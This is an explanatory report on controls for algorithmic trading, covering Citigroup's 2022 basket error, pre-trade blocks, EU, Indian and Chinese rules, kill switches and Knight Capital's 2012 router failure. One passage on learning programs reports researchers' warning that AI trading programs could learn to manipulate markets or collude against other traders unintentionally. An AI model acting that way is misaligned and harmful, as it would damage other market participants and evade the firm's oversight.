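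The hard blocks stopped any order in a single company's shares worth more than $2 billion or for more than 200 million shares. Another window then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". An execution program began to sell the shares in small pieces scheduled over the rest of the day.

The FCA set out what happened to the orders:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
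|---|---|---|
| Trader enters the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stop some orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| Execution system does not accept some orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic checks suspend some orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders remain available to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

One check during trading stopped the sale of a share once its price had moved by 15 percent. Staff had raised that threshold from 5 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody had reviewed it since. The check suspended only eight orders.

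The firm's monitoring staff did not stop the sale either. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not pass them on. As prices fell, people on that desk called other trading desks and checked newswires to find out why. A separate monitoring team, whose software had filtered out most of the alerts, emailed about the problem at 09:31.

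By then the trader had found the error. At 09:07 the trader saw a large and growing negative position in European shares on a risk report and went back to the basket. Cancelling it took several attempts, and the last orders stopped at 09:10:30. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4 percent below its previous close.

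### Why the blocks let the basket through

The $2 billion limit applied to each company's shares separately. The intended basket would have averaged about $166,000 per company, so the limit was about 12,000 times the average order. The 291 orders that passed the hard blocks averaged more than $670 million each. As in the SEC's example, orders that were each acceptable on their own added up to a disastrous total.

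London had no hard block on the total. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in May 2013, and the FCA concluded that the same control in London would have stopped the whole basket. A hard block at 95 percent of a share's average daily volume would also have stopped it. The London firm had such a block but applied it only to orders that went straight to venues or outside brokers, and the basket's orders went through the firm's execution algorithms.

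The firm changed its limits within eleven days. It cut the hard limit for one company's shares from $2 billion to $250 million, returned the price check to 5 percent, and extended the volume block to orders like these. It also added a hard limit of $4 billion on a whole basket, the same as in New York. That limit is still generous, because a mistaken basket of $3.9 billion, 67 times what the trader intended, would pass it. The firm would then rely on its checks on individual orders to catch the mistake.

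In May 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30 percent discount for settling. It was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator. The PRA considered the failings worse because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's controls since 2018. The firm's own auditors had reported in August 2020 that nobody was checking whether traders were right to override soft blocks. People learn to click through warnings that appear often and usually for no good reason. In November 2020, another trader on the desk closed a warning window and sent orders with unintended price limits, then explained that the warning appeared frequently.

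### Making blocks harder to bypass

In 2024, ESMA and national regulators followed up on the market fall of May 2022 by reviewing firms' pre-trade controls. They found that most firms had such controls but that their quality varied. ESMA now tells firms that hard blocks are mandatory and soft blocks strongly recommended. It does not count a block as hard if a trader or trading desk can override it. Traders must also not be able to get round a hard block by changing its settings or by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones.

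RTS 6 lets a firm release a blocked order in exceptional circumstances, for a specific trade, if the risk management function verifies it and a designated person authorises it. This moves the decision to someone who has less reason than the trader to rush the order through.

ESMA recommends that traders have to take an active step to continue past a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details. At Citigroup, this might have made the trader look again at the field containing 58 million. ESMA also wants monitoring staff to be alerted when an order triggers several soft blocks. FINRA praises firms that give staff written steps for reviewing a blocked order, make them record why they released it, and have a supervisor review those reasons separately. These measures take time, so they are practical only if soft blocks are fairly rare.

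### Orders that pass every check

A pre-trade check cannot establish why a trader sent an order, so it can let through spoofing like Sarao's. His program made 81,000 changes in one day, or about three a second over eight hours. A message limit designed to catch a program sending hundreds of messages a second would not have stopped him.

The US rule leaves the search for manipulation mainly to surveillance after the fact. The immediate reports it requires cover only completed trades, so they would have shown a broker very little of what Sarao was doing. RTS 6 requires a separate automated surveillance system that covers every order and trade, including orders from customers with direct electronic access. The system must be able to replay past activity and normally has to produce alerts by the start of the next trading day.

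Firms do not always do this surveillance well. FINRA's examiners found that some brokers had not reviewed their trades for possible manipulation at all. In August 2022, the FCA fined Citigroup's London firm £12.6 million for gaps in its surveillance for market abuse, which were separate from the basket error three months earlier.

Pre-trade checks also have trouble catching legitimate orders that are too large for the market, such as the fund's futures sale in the 2010 flash crash. FINRA suggests that brokers watch how far the price has moved since the first piece of a large order went out. Citigroup's 15 percent check worked this way, and a lower threshold would have suspended more of the basket.

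Even a well-set check covers only the orders that pass through one firm. A trader who uses two brokers gets a separate limit at each, and neither broker can add up the trader's orders across both. If a hundred firms sell at once, each can stay within its limits while the price collapses.

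## Notifying, testing and labelling algorithms

Pre-trade checks stop a faulty program only once it is sending orders. Regulators in the EU, India and China also try to act earlier, by requiring firms or investors to report algorithmic trading and, in many cases, to test their programs. In the EU and India, firms must also be able to link each order to the program behind it, so that an investigator can find the cause of a problem.

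### Notification in the EU

Article 17 of MiFID II requires a firm that trades by algorithm to notify its home regulator that it does so. If it trades this way as a member of a venue in another country, it must also notify that country's regulator. The directive does not require firms to register the algorithms themselves, although people often say it does. A firm with 200 programs makes the same notification as a firm with one, and no regulator has to approve a program before the firm uses it.

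The home regulator may then require the firm to describe its strategies, the limits on its systems, its main controls and its testing, regularly or on a single occasion. The firm must keep records that let the regulator check its compliance. High-frequency traders must also store every order in time sequence, including cancelled ones. Those records matter most in a case like Sarao's, where hardly any of the orders led to trades.

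An earlier draft of MiFID II would have required every firm active in computer-based trading to describe its strategies to regulators at least once a year, according to *Regulatory scrutiny of algorithmic trading systems*, which the UK government published while the directive was still in draft. The final text requires a description only if the regulator asks for one.

Notification gives a regulator a list of firms to question, but the list has become less informative. ESMA now calls professional trading without algorithms an exception, so a complete list would include nearly every professional trading firm. Firms also face a different procedure in each country, and FIA's *MiFID II* page lists the procedures of 17 national authorities. The power to make a firm describe its algorithmic trading is more useful than the list, provided the regulator has staff who can understand the description.

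There is a good case against requiring regulators to approve each program. A regulator would have to understand thousands of programs and review them again after each change. If an approved program then disrupted the market, the firm could cite the approval in its defence. Article 17 avoids this by keeping the firm responsible for its programs throughout.

### From design to first trade

The detailed testing duties are in RTS 6, a European Commission standard. Suppose a firm writes a program that buys a large block of shares in small pieces over a day. The firm needs a set method for developing and testing the program before it goes live. The method must ensure that the program does not behave in unintended ways, follows the venue's rules and keeps working when markets are under stress. The firm must also be able to switch the program off if necessary. Someone designated by senior management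 must then authorise its use.

The sign-off lets an investigator identify who gave approval, and it gives that person a reason to read the test results. It works only if staff know they need it, and the Citigroup traders who kept changing a size limit did not know this.

Under RTS 6, a firm does not have to test a program that only decides what to buy if a person then places the order by hand. The Commission reasoned that testing should depend on how much a program could disturb the market.

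The firm next runs a conformance test, which checks that its program interacts correctly with the venue's matching system and processes the venue's market data properly. If the firm reaches the venue through a broker's systems, it tests against those instead. It must repeat the test before a material update to the program, or when the venue or broker materially changes the systems involved. Conformance tests are good at finding misread messages and wrongly formatted orders, but they would not have caught Sarao's program, because its orders were valid and did what he wanted.

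The firm must test the program's behaviour in an environment separate from its live trading systems, so that a test order doesn't reach the market by accident. It can build this environment itself or use one from a venue, broker or software supplier, but it remains responsible for the testing.

A test environment cannot easily reproduce how other traders will react. In the official account of the 2010 flash crash, the fund's program sold faster because its own selling helped to raise the trading volume. If the fund had tested the program on a recording of an earlier day, the recorded volume would have stayed the same however much the program sold. The program would have passed the test without the fund discovering this danger.

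Before a program goes live, the firm must limit how many instruments it trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it builds up, and how many venues it uses. The Commission wants these limits to be cautious and wants staff to watch the program more closely than usual, even if it has already run successfully at another venue. RTS 6 sets no figures or duration for these limits, so a firm in a hurry could set them loosely. But a cautious launch limits the damage from whatever the tests missed, without requiring the firm to predict what that will be.

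### After launch

Once a year the firm must stress-test its systems and controls. It checks that the systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the past six months. ESMA acknowledges that the volume test is harder to run, because it has to cover everything from creating an order to processing the completed trade. For that test, ESMA asks for "a reasonable level of assurance".

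Doubling a recent peak is a clear standard that an examiner can check, but it may be too low after a quiet six months. Data traffic in Eurodollar futures rose about tenfold in 2019. The test also measures only capacity, so a firm could run it many times without discovering a fault like the missing price that misled Citigroup's trader.

The stress test is part of an annual self-assessment. The firm's risk managers review its algorithms, its approval process and its plans for operating in an emergency, then write a report. Internal auditors check the report, senior managers approve it, and the firm must fix any problems found. ESMA wants the report to state whether the firm complies with each article of RTS 6. UK firms follow much the same steps, and the FCA's October 2025 version of the self-assessment article differs from the EU's mainly in its references to UK law.

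RTS 6 does not require firms to send the report to a regulator, although a regulator can ask for it. The usefulness of the self-assessment therefore depends on the firm's willingness to act on its own findings. Citigroup's auditors had warned about unchecked overrides of soft blocks 21 months before the basket error.

Between annual reviews, a designated person must review any material change to the live trading systems before it happens, with more scrutiny for bigger changes. The firm must tell the traders in charge of the algorithm, as well as its compliance and risk staff, about changes to how its systems work. It must also record what changed in the software, when, and who made and approved the change. The review should also check for unintended changes. At Citigroup in January 2021, redundant checks were turned off intentionally, but a bug disabled others too. A reviewer who confirmed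 only that the redundant checks were off would have missed this.

### Labels on orders

RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to identify the algorithm responsible for each order it sends to a venue, along with the trader, trading desk or client. One purpose is to let the firm cancel the right orders in an emergency. A single order may involve two programs, one that chooses which shares to buy and another that decides how to buy them. JWG's *Algo trading*, a consultancy's guide to MiFID II, explains that firms must identify the two programs separately.

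An algorithm identifier can save an investigator a lot of work. Suppose a share price collapses and one firm sent 50,000 orders in the minute before. The identifiers could show that 48,000 came from one program, so the investigator would know which change records to request. If somebody had updated the program that morning, the records would show who made the change and who approved it. Identifiers can also show that a single program alternated between large sell orders and small buy orders, which may indicate spoofing.

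Identifiers are useful only if firms agree on what counts as one algorithm. ESMA found that some firms might treat trading in many instruments and venues as a single strategy, while others might claim to have thousands. An investigator would learn very little from an identifier that covered everything a firm does, and thousands of identifiers could split one program's activity across many codes. ESMA now defines a strategy as decision logic that pursues a set trading objective, such as profiting from price gaps, through one or more algorithms. Each strategy must also produce observable trading behaviour that is distinguishable from that of other strategies.

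A dishonest trader can still mislabel an order. Sarao told Eurex that he did not use a program, and he could have repeated the lie in a label he supplied himself. India has reduced this problem by basing the label on the route an order takes.

### India's register of retail algorithms

India has something much closer to the register that people imagine MiFID II contains. *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), from the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's securities regulator, sets out rules for ordinary investors. The rules cover programs that send orders through a broker's application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software communicate with the broker's. A broker needs the exchange's permission for each algorithm it offers to customers, and further approval for any change. The exchange issues an identifier that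 every order from the algorithm must carry, and can use it to shut off only that algorithm's orders.

SEBI does not regulate the companies that sell these programs. They must meet criteria set by the exchanges and act as the broker's agents, so the broker must deal with customers' complaints. Much like the SEC, SEBI put the responsibility on a firm it already licensed.

Customers who write their own programs face lighter rules. They have to register a program only if it sends more than ten orders a second to one exchange, according to *NSE Releases Implementation Standards for Retail Participation in Algorithmic Trading*, the law firm Finsec Law's summary of rules from the National Stock Exchange of India (NSE). Brokers must reject orders above that rate from unregistered programs. The count includes changes and cancellations, according to the broker FYERS's *SEBI Algo Trading Rules and Regulations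 in India*, and most retail traders stay below the limit. Their orders carry a generic identifier, which shows that a program sent them but not which one.

The NSE treats every order that arrives through a customer's API as algorithmic, so a customer cannot avoid the label by claiming to have typed the order. The exchange's computers also reject orders with inconsistent codes, such as an order marked as manual that carries an algorithm's identifier.

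SEBI also divides programs by whether users can see how they work. A "white box" program discloses its logic, so that a user could reproduce its decisions, while a "black box" program does not. Anyone who provides a black box must register as a research analyst, a profession that SEBI does regulate, and keep a detailed research report on each program. The provider only has to confirm to the exchange that the report exists, so the exchange may never read it. In practice, the rule lets SEBI hold a registered person responsible and demand the report after something goes wrong.

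### Fixed addresses and a loophole

Most retail programs in India must run on the broker's own servers. NSE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025) explains that this keeps risk management under the broker's control. Customers who write their own programs may run them elsewhere, but only from a static IP address, a fixed number that identifies their internet connection. The broker keeps a list of approved addresses and rejects orders from others. This makes a stolen password less useful and lets the broker identify which customer's connection an order came from.

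The rules took much longer to introduce than SEBI had planned. They were due to start on 1 August 2025, but the exchanges published the detailed requirements only on 22 July and modified them in September. SEBI postponed the start to October, then extended the deadline again, acknowledging that most brokers still needed more time to change their systems (SEBI, 2025). Brokers that were not ready had to apply to register a product and at least one strategy by the end of October, complete registration in November, and take part in a practice trading session by 3 January 2026. SEBI barred those that missed these milestones from taking on new retail customers for API trading.

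The full rules have applied to all brokers since 1 April 2026. On that date, FYERS began rejecting orders from unregistered addresses and requiring customers to log in with two-factor authentication every trading day, according to FYERS's *What are the new SEBI rules for retail algo trading*. Another large broker, Angel One, also began accepting API orders only from registered addresses.

By November the exemption for people who write their own programs was causing trouble. *શેરબજારમાં અલ્ગો ટ્રેડિંગના નિયમો બદલાયા* (Akila News, 2026) reported that the NSE issued a circular on 20 November telling brokers not to give static IP access to customers who used ready-made programs from other companies. Part of the exemption's appeal is that a customer can run a slow program without registering it or hosting it with the broker. A static IP address shows where an order came from but not who wrote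 the program.

To qualify for the exception, customers must now sign a statement that they are eligible. They also give up the right to use the exchange's complaints process for losses caused by their program's logic. A broker that fails to obtain the statement faces a penalty of ₹5,000 per customer, up to a total of ₹100,000, according to Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026). A broker reaches that maximum at 20 missing statements, so one with 1,000 missing would pay only ₹100 for each.

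The penalty looks too small to deter a large broker, and the signed statement may do little to help customers. Someone who signs it while using a bought program has neither an exchange-approved product nor access to the complaints process. The distinction between bought programs and customers' own may also become harder to apply as AI coding tools let people with no programming knowledge make working programs.

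### Reporting before trading in China

China requires investors to report program trading before they start. The China Securities Regulatory Commission's rules for the stock market took effect in October 2024. A broker's customer reports to the broker, which checks the information and must confirm the report before the customer can trade. The report covers the investor's account, funds (including borrowed money), type of strategy, maximum order rate and software. Investors must update it after a significant change.

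The Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing stock exchanges added thresholds for high-frequency trading in July 2025. An account qualifies if it sends at least 300 orders and cancellations in one second, or at least 20,000 in a day. Its owner must also report where the servers are, how the system performed in tests and what will happen if it fails. The exchanges may charge these accounts higher fees.

Such reports give the authorities information that a broker's checks cannot. If many investors report similar strategies and large debts, the exchange can see a shared risk even though each investor is within its own limits. The exchange relies on investors to describe their strategies accurately, but it can compare the stated order rate with the orders it receives.

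Sarao's program shows how much the choice of threshold matters. It averaged about three changes a second, so it could have stayed below India's limit of ten, although bursts might have exceeded that limit. Its 81,000 changes in a day were about four times China's daily threshold. A per-second limit helps find very fast programs, while a daily total also helps find slower ones that run all day.

### When the program learns

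Change control assumes that a program stays the same until somebody edits it. Many trading programs now use machine learning to derive their rules from data, and they can derive new rules as more data arrives. Their behaviour can then change a great deal without anyone editing the code.

ESMA counts a change as material if it could affect how an algorithm, trading system or strategy behaves, how risky it is, or whether it complies with the rules. Firms must retest after every such change, and must approve it and record when it happened. ESMA's examples of changes that should make a firm consider retesting include new decision rules, a move into new markets, a different data supplier, and retraining or modifying a machine-learning component. The guidance is not binding, and it sets no numerical threshold for how much behaviour has to change.

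Periodic retraining fits this system fairly well. A firm that retrains its program every month can treat the result as a new version, run the tests again and ask the designated person to approve it. Small adjustments are harder to manage, and ESMA warns that they can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a weekly adjustment makes a program's orders 2 percent larger. After 35 weeks, the orders are twice their original size. A firm that compares each version only with the previous week's would see just a 2 percent change, so it should compare each one with the last version it fully tested.

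A program that learns from every trade is a more serious problem, because the firm cannot repeat the whole testing process after each trade. Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl argue in *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective* that existing requirements are obsolete for this kind of trading. They warn that such programs could manipulate a market, or learn to cooperate at other traders' expense, without anyone intending it. A test before launch may not reveal behaviour that develops only when a program interacts with others.

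Azzutti and colleagues are right about the limits of testing, but their verdict goes too far. The launch limits in RTS 6 can contain a program whatever it learns, as long as the program cannot alter them and the firm does not remove them too soon. A firm could also test a range of behaviour instead of a single version. The program could then adjust itself within fixed bounds on, for example, order size and cancellation rate, and the firm would suspend it for retesting if it went outside them. This would catch a program that became more aggressive, but it could miss one that learned to manipulate prices with orders of ordinary size.

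India's rules are harder to reconcile with learning programs. If the logic of a black box changes at all, its provider must register it as a new algorithm and write a new research report. Read literally, that would require a new registration every time the program learned something. SEBI could decide that "logic" covers only the method of learning, but then a program could change its behaviour completely without a new registration. In October 2026 SEBI was still finalising guidelines on responsible AI, according to Business Standard's *Sebi reviews short selling, SLB rules; plans AI sandbox, bond market-making* (2026).

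Sometimes the change happens at another company. A trading firm might pay an AI company for access to a language model that turns news reports into buy or sell signals for the firm's program. If the AI company updates the model, the firm's trading may change even though its own code has not. ESMA's examples mention replacing a supplier but not an update by an existing one, although its definition covers any modification that may alter behaviour.

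The firm is still responsible for software it buys, but it cannot approve or record an update it doesn't know about. It therefore needs a contract that either keeps it on a fixed version of the model or gives it enough notice to test a new one. It can also run the same set of old news reports through the model every morning before trading starts, and keep the program switched off if the answers have changed by more than a set amount.

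## Stopping a program that goes wrong

Some programs will pass every test and still go wrong while trading. The firm that runs the program, the broker whose identifier it uses, or the venue that receives its orders can then stop it, or a circuit breaker can pause the whole market. Stops farther from the program interrupt more unrelated trading, and whoever operates them knows less about the fault.

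### Who can stop what

A firm can cancel its own orders and switch off its program without getting permission or proving a fault. It knows what the program was supposed to do, so it can often spot a problem before outsiders can, and it can stop one program while the others keep running. The disruption falls mainly on the firm, which may be left with half-finished trades. But this works only if the firm notices the problem and wants to end it, and Sarao didn't want to switch his program off, though he could have at any time.

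Under the version of RTS 6 that the FCA enforces in the UK, a broker that lets customers use its trading code must be able to stop a customer's orders and automatically block or cancel orders that exceed the broker's risk limits. It must also be able to suspend a customer if it is no longer satisfied that the customer's access is consistent with fair and orderly trading, so it needs a reason for doubt but not proof of misconduct.

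The broker assigns a code to each customer, trading desk and trader, so it can cut off one desk without affecting the others. If a customer shares its access with its own clients, the broker must be able to tell those clients' orders apart, though it need not know who the clients are. Cutting off a customer also blocks the orders it needs to close its positions. A customer with a second broker can keep trading there.

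The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), known as RTS 7, lets a trading venue suspend a member's access on its own initiative or at the request of the member, the regulator or the clearing firm that guarantees the member's trades. The grounds for cancelling the member's orders are narrower. The venue can cancel them if the member asks because it is technically unable to do so itself, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or if the venue or the regulator has suspended the member. When the member is a broker, cancelling its orders may also cancel those of many customers who did nothing wrong.

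A circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone, usually because a price has moved too far. Nobody has to identify a faulty program first, and there may not be one. The five-second pause that ended the fall in E-Mini futures in 2010 worked this way. US exchanges have since added limit up-limit down, which keeps trades in a share within a moving price band. EU venues must already have some means of managing volatility. ESMA's *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification* (2025) includes a draft standard on circuit breakers, which could be trading halts, price collars or other mechanisms, according to CMS's *ESMA’s Final Reports on Order Execution Policies*.

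A pause also stops traders with an urgent and legitimate need to trade, such as a fund trying to reduce its risk. Traders who expect a pause may hurry to sell before it begins, which would make prices fall faster.

### What a European firm must be able to cancel

Article 12 of RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately, in an emergency, any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues it uses. The European Commission calls this "kill functionality". It covers orders from individual traders, trading desks and, where applicable, clients. The law firm Charles Russell Speechlys notes that the UK has kept the requirement since leaving the EU.

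To cancel only some orders, a firm has to know where each one came from, so the same article requires the firm to trace orders to their source. Suppose a firm runs 40 programs with 9,000 orders outstanding, and one program malfunctions. If the firm cannot pick out that program's orders, it must either leave them in the market or cancel all 9,000.

Under ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), a firm with several trading systems may use a combination of switches and procedures instead of connecting every system to a single cancel button. However, a single decision must be enough to withdraw all the firm's orders, or any subset of them, immediately. ESMA also suggested that a firm with one unified system could put a button at the top and use gradual procedures to avoid disrupting the market.

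This is a sensible answer, because software that links every system could itself fail. But it also allows slow arrangements. A firm with five systems could plan for one manager to telephone five technicians, and it would have to try this to learn whether it was quick enough. RTS 6 does require a written policy on using the kill functionality, as part of emergency plans that the firm must test every year.

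Firms can also stop an algorithm in one instrument, in one market or for one client before stopping it altogether, as ESMA describes in its 2026 guidance. If the algorithm comes from an outside supplier, the firm must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent.

### What the American rule leaves out

The SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5* requires brokers to reject bad orders before they enter the market, but its text does not mention a kill switch. A broker can use the same power to block all of a customer's new orders, for instance by cutting the customer's credit limit to zero. Earlier orders that are still in the order book can still trade, and the rule has no equivalent of Article 12 for them.

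Some firms wanted to use cancellation instead of a pre-trade check. Their systems would send an order that broke a limit and then immediately send a cancellation, a method called "chase and cancel". SEC staff rejected this in 2014 because the order might trade before the cancellation arrived.

The SEC has nevertheless read the rule's general requirement to manage the risks of market access as including a duty to plan for emergencies. It faulted Knight Capital for giving its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. FINRA's 2015 *Guidance on Effective Supervision and Control Practices* suggests that firms have a way to disable an algorithm quickly "with a minimal number of steps", but unlike Article 12, it is not law. A European firm that cannot cancel its orders is in breach even if nothing has gone wrong. To fault a US broker for the same gap, an examiner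 would have to argue that the broker's controls as a whole were not reasonably designed.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its main systems, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to trading venues. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the router failed.

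Knight wrote new code for the router so that its customers could take part in a programme the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch for ordinary investors' orders. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker that tells the router which function to run. The flag had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it.

Power Peg used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would send orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

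Knight began installing the new code on 27 July 2012, a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. At 8:01 on the morning of the launch, an internal system began emailing staff about a router error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff did not generally read such messages, and nobody acted on them.

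When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders for customers whose purchases and sales were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. The flag then switched on Power Peg on those servers too.

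Knight took about 45 minutes to stop the orders. By then, the router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totalling more than 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The trading also moved prices, so some other investors got worse prices than they should have and others got better ones.

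Knight settled in October 2013 without admitting or denying the findings. It paid a $12 million penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. This was the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the market access rule.

### The chances to prevent or stop it

The SEC's order identifies several points at which Knight could have prevented the incident or limited the damage:

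| When | What happened | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Knight moved Power Peg's counter | A retest of Power Peg |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician missed the eighth server | A second technician to check the installation |
| 8:01 to 9:30 on 1 August | Staff received 97 emails about an error | An alert that someone had a duty to act on |
| After the 9:30 opening | The router sent far more orders than customers' orders required | A check comparing orders leaving the router with those entering it |
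| As positions built up | An internal account exceeded its $2 million limit | An automatic block tied to the limit |
| During the 45 minutes | Technicians searched for the fault during live trading | Guidance on when to disconnect the router |

The retest, the second technician and the alert could each have prevented the incident, but each guards against a particular kind of mistake. Comparing the router's output with its input would have worked whatever the cause. If customers have asked for 50,000 shares in total, the router should not buy 60,000, and a computer can check this without any information about Power Peg. ESMA now expects European firms to run such a check on the combined size of the small orders that a large order is split into, to catch loops.

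The $2 million limit applied to an account that held trades Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, fast enough to pass the limit in about a second. But the limit was not connected to the systems that sent orders, so passing it had no effect.

Senior staff saw large positions building in the account when the market opened. Their monitoring screen showed positions but not the limits, gave no automatic alerts, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account also held positions from other sources, staff could not quickly work out where the new ones had come from.

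The purchases and short sales also nearly cancelled out, so a manager who looked only at the difference between them would have seen about $350 million when $6.65 billion was at risk.

Circuit breakers would have been a poor substitute for these checks. Knight was trading 154 stocks by mistake, and the SEC counted 75 in which Knight accounted for more than a fifth of the trading and contributed to a price move of over 5 percent. In many of the others, the price may not have moved far enough to trigger a pause.

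Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally kept using data from a weekend test after real trading resumed, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. In its reviews under the market access rule, it never considered that the router might malfunction. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate, which because of a drafting error stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule.

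### Detection and authority

RTS 6 requires a firm's monitoring system to produce an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. At its average pace, Knight's router would have made about 7,400 trades and built up $12 million of positions in those five seconds. If someone had then taken two minutes to understand the alert and act, the positions would have reached about $300 million. A program this fast should be blocked automatically first, and a person should then decide what happens next.

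The person responsible for stopping a program needs the authority to halt a profitable business, perhaps on incomplete evidence. Knight relied mainly on its technology team, which had no procedures for this kind of incident. A technician who disconnects the main router over what turns out to be a minor fault may have to explain the lost business, so it is natural to keep looking for the cause instead. A written rule for when to disconnect makes the decision easier. Knight could have told its staff, for example, to disconnect the router whenever unexplained positions passed $10 million, and to investigate afterwards.

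In European firms, the trader in charge of an algorithm and a risk control function that does not report to the trader must both monitor it in real time. ESMA does not accept an IT department as the risk control function because IT staff lack the powers and procedures to challenge a trader. Regulators, venues and brokers must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times. Firms must periodically test their contact arrangements so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

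### A separate route and a safe state

The mechanism for stopping a program should not depend on the system that has failed. *Taming Runaway Algos in the Wake of Knight* (Flanagan, 2012), a trade-press article published a week after the Knight incident, quoted Michael Chin, chief executive of the risk software company Mantara, who argued that monitoring must sit outside the trading system so that one failure cannot disable both. Mantara sold a hardware switch that ended a program's session by sending commands to the firm's network equipment. Chin had a commercial interest in the argument, but Knight's experience supports it. The flood of trades that Knight's monitoring screen was supposed to reveal made the screen unreliable.

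Cutting the connection stops new orders, but orders already at the venue may stay in the book and be executed, and the firm has lost its usual way to cancel them. RTS 7 lets a member ask the venue to cancel its orders when it cannot do so itself. The firm should know whom to call at each venue and how to prove its identity. Cancelling can be slow even with a working connection, as it was for the Citigroup trader who needed several attempts in 2022.

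A firm also needs to know what state it is returning its systems to. Restoring the previous version of a program is often a reasonable response to a bad update, but it was dangerous at Knight because incoming orders now carried a flag that switched on Power Peg in the old code. It would have been safe only if Knight had also stopped sending the router orders with that flag. A router that sends no orders is a much simpler safe state, and it would have let Knight's technicians look for the fault without adding to the losses.

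Restarting requires similar care, since the people losing business will want to resume quickly. Under RTS 6, a designated staff member decides whether to restart after an execution throttle. In the United States, if a credit limit has blocked a customer's orders, the broker may raise the limit if the circumstances justify it. SEC staff expect the broker to follow its supervisory procedures and record its reasons.

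### Stopping halfway through a hedge

Stopping the router did not remove Knight's unwanted positions. A kill switch cancels only orders that have not yet traded. A completed trade is a contract with another party, who may already have resold the shares. Exchanges sometimes cancel trades, as they did after the flash crash, and US exchanges have rules for cancelling "clearly erroneous" ones. But cancelling a trade can hurt the innocent party on the other side, so a firm cannot count on it.

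A stop can even create a risky position. Suppose a program is meant to buy $10 million of shares and then sell $10 million of index futures, so that a gain on one roughly offsets a loss on the other. If someone uses the kill switch between the two trades, the firm owns $10 million of shares with no protection, and a 3 percent fall in the market would cost it $300,000. Citigroup lost money in a similar way in 2018, when only half of a matching purchase and sale reached the closing auction.

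RTS 6 requires firms to have emergency plans that include other ways of managing outstanding orders and positions if a program goes wrong. Firms must also be able to shut a program down without causing disorderly trading. The European Commission leaves the method to each firm.

One option is to block orders that would increase the firm's risk but allow those that reduce it. In the example, the program could still sell the futures but could not buy more shares. This works only if the firm has an accurate record of its positions from a source other than the faulty program. RTS 6 helps by requiring firms to compare their records with those of venues and brokers, in real time if the venues and brokers supply the data that quickly. Knight could not have relied on this method in the first few minutes, because its staff did not yet understand the positions they were seeing.

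The alternative is to cancel everything and have a trader complete the hedge by hand through a separate system, which leaves the firm exposed until the trader finishes. That exposure is worth accepting when a program is adding $148 million of unwanted positions every minute. If the fault is costing $1,000 a minute, the firm would do better to let the program finish the hedge and then stop it. The person in charge therefore needs to know quickly how fast the losses are growing and which trades are incomplete. AI agents raise the same problem. In *Useful Is Not Governable*, meelod asks what happens to actions already in progress when someone stops an agent.

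Stopping a program can also harm the wider market. A market maker's kill switch removes its offers to buy and sell, which other traders may rely on. If several market makers use their switches at once, there may be few offers left, and a modest order could move the price sharply. Some researchers blame a withdrawal of this kind for much of the flash crash. A gradual withdrawal would disrupt the market less, but it leaves a faulty program's orders in place for longer. A firm can limit both problems by cancelling the faulty program's orders at once and withdrawing its healthy programs more slowly, if it needs to withdraw them at all.

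## Judging whether the controls worked

The SEC meant its market access rule to protect the finances of brokers and other market participants, the integrity of trading and the stability of the financial system. If the rule worked, serious errors should have become rarer or smaller since 2011, shares should be no harder to trade than before, and the protection should be worth what brokers spend on it.

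Errors are the hardest of these to measure. The SEC predicted in 2010 that price checks would reduce "broken trades", which an exchange cancels because of an obvious mistake. Anyone with the exchanges' records could count these, but the count would omit mistaken trades that the exchange lets stand. A better measure would compare the value of mistaken orders that reached the market, per trillion dollars traded, with the value of those the checks stopped. Much of that information is in firms' own logs. Deutsche Bundesbank (2016) said little was known about the extent and effects of high-frequency trading because data were scarce.

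Researchers have mostly studied liquidity instead, because they can measure it with exchange data. Liquidity is the ease of trading quickly without moving the price. One measure is the quoted spread, the gap between the highest price a buyer offers and the lowest price a seller will accept. The effective spread compares the price of each trade with the midpoint of that gap, so it is closer to what traders pay. Depth is the quantity available at or near the best buying and selling prices, and price impact is how far the price moves after a trade.

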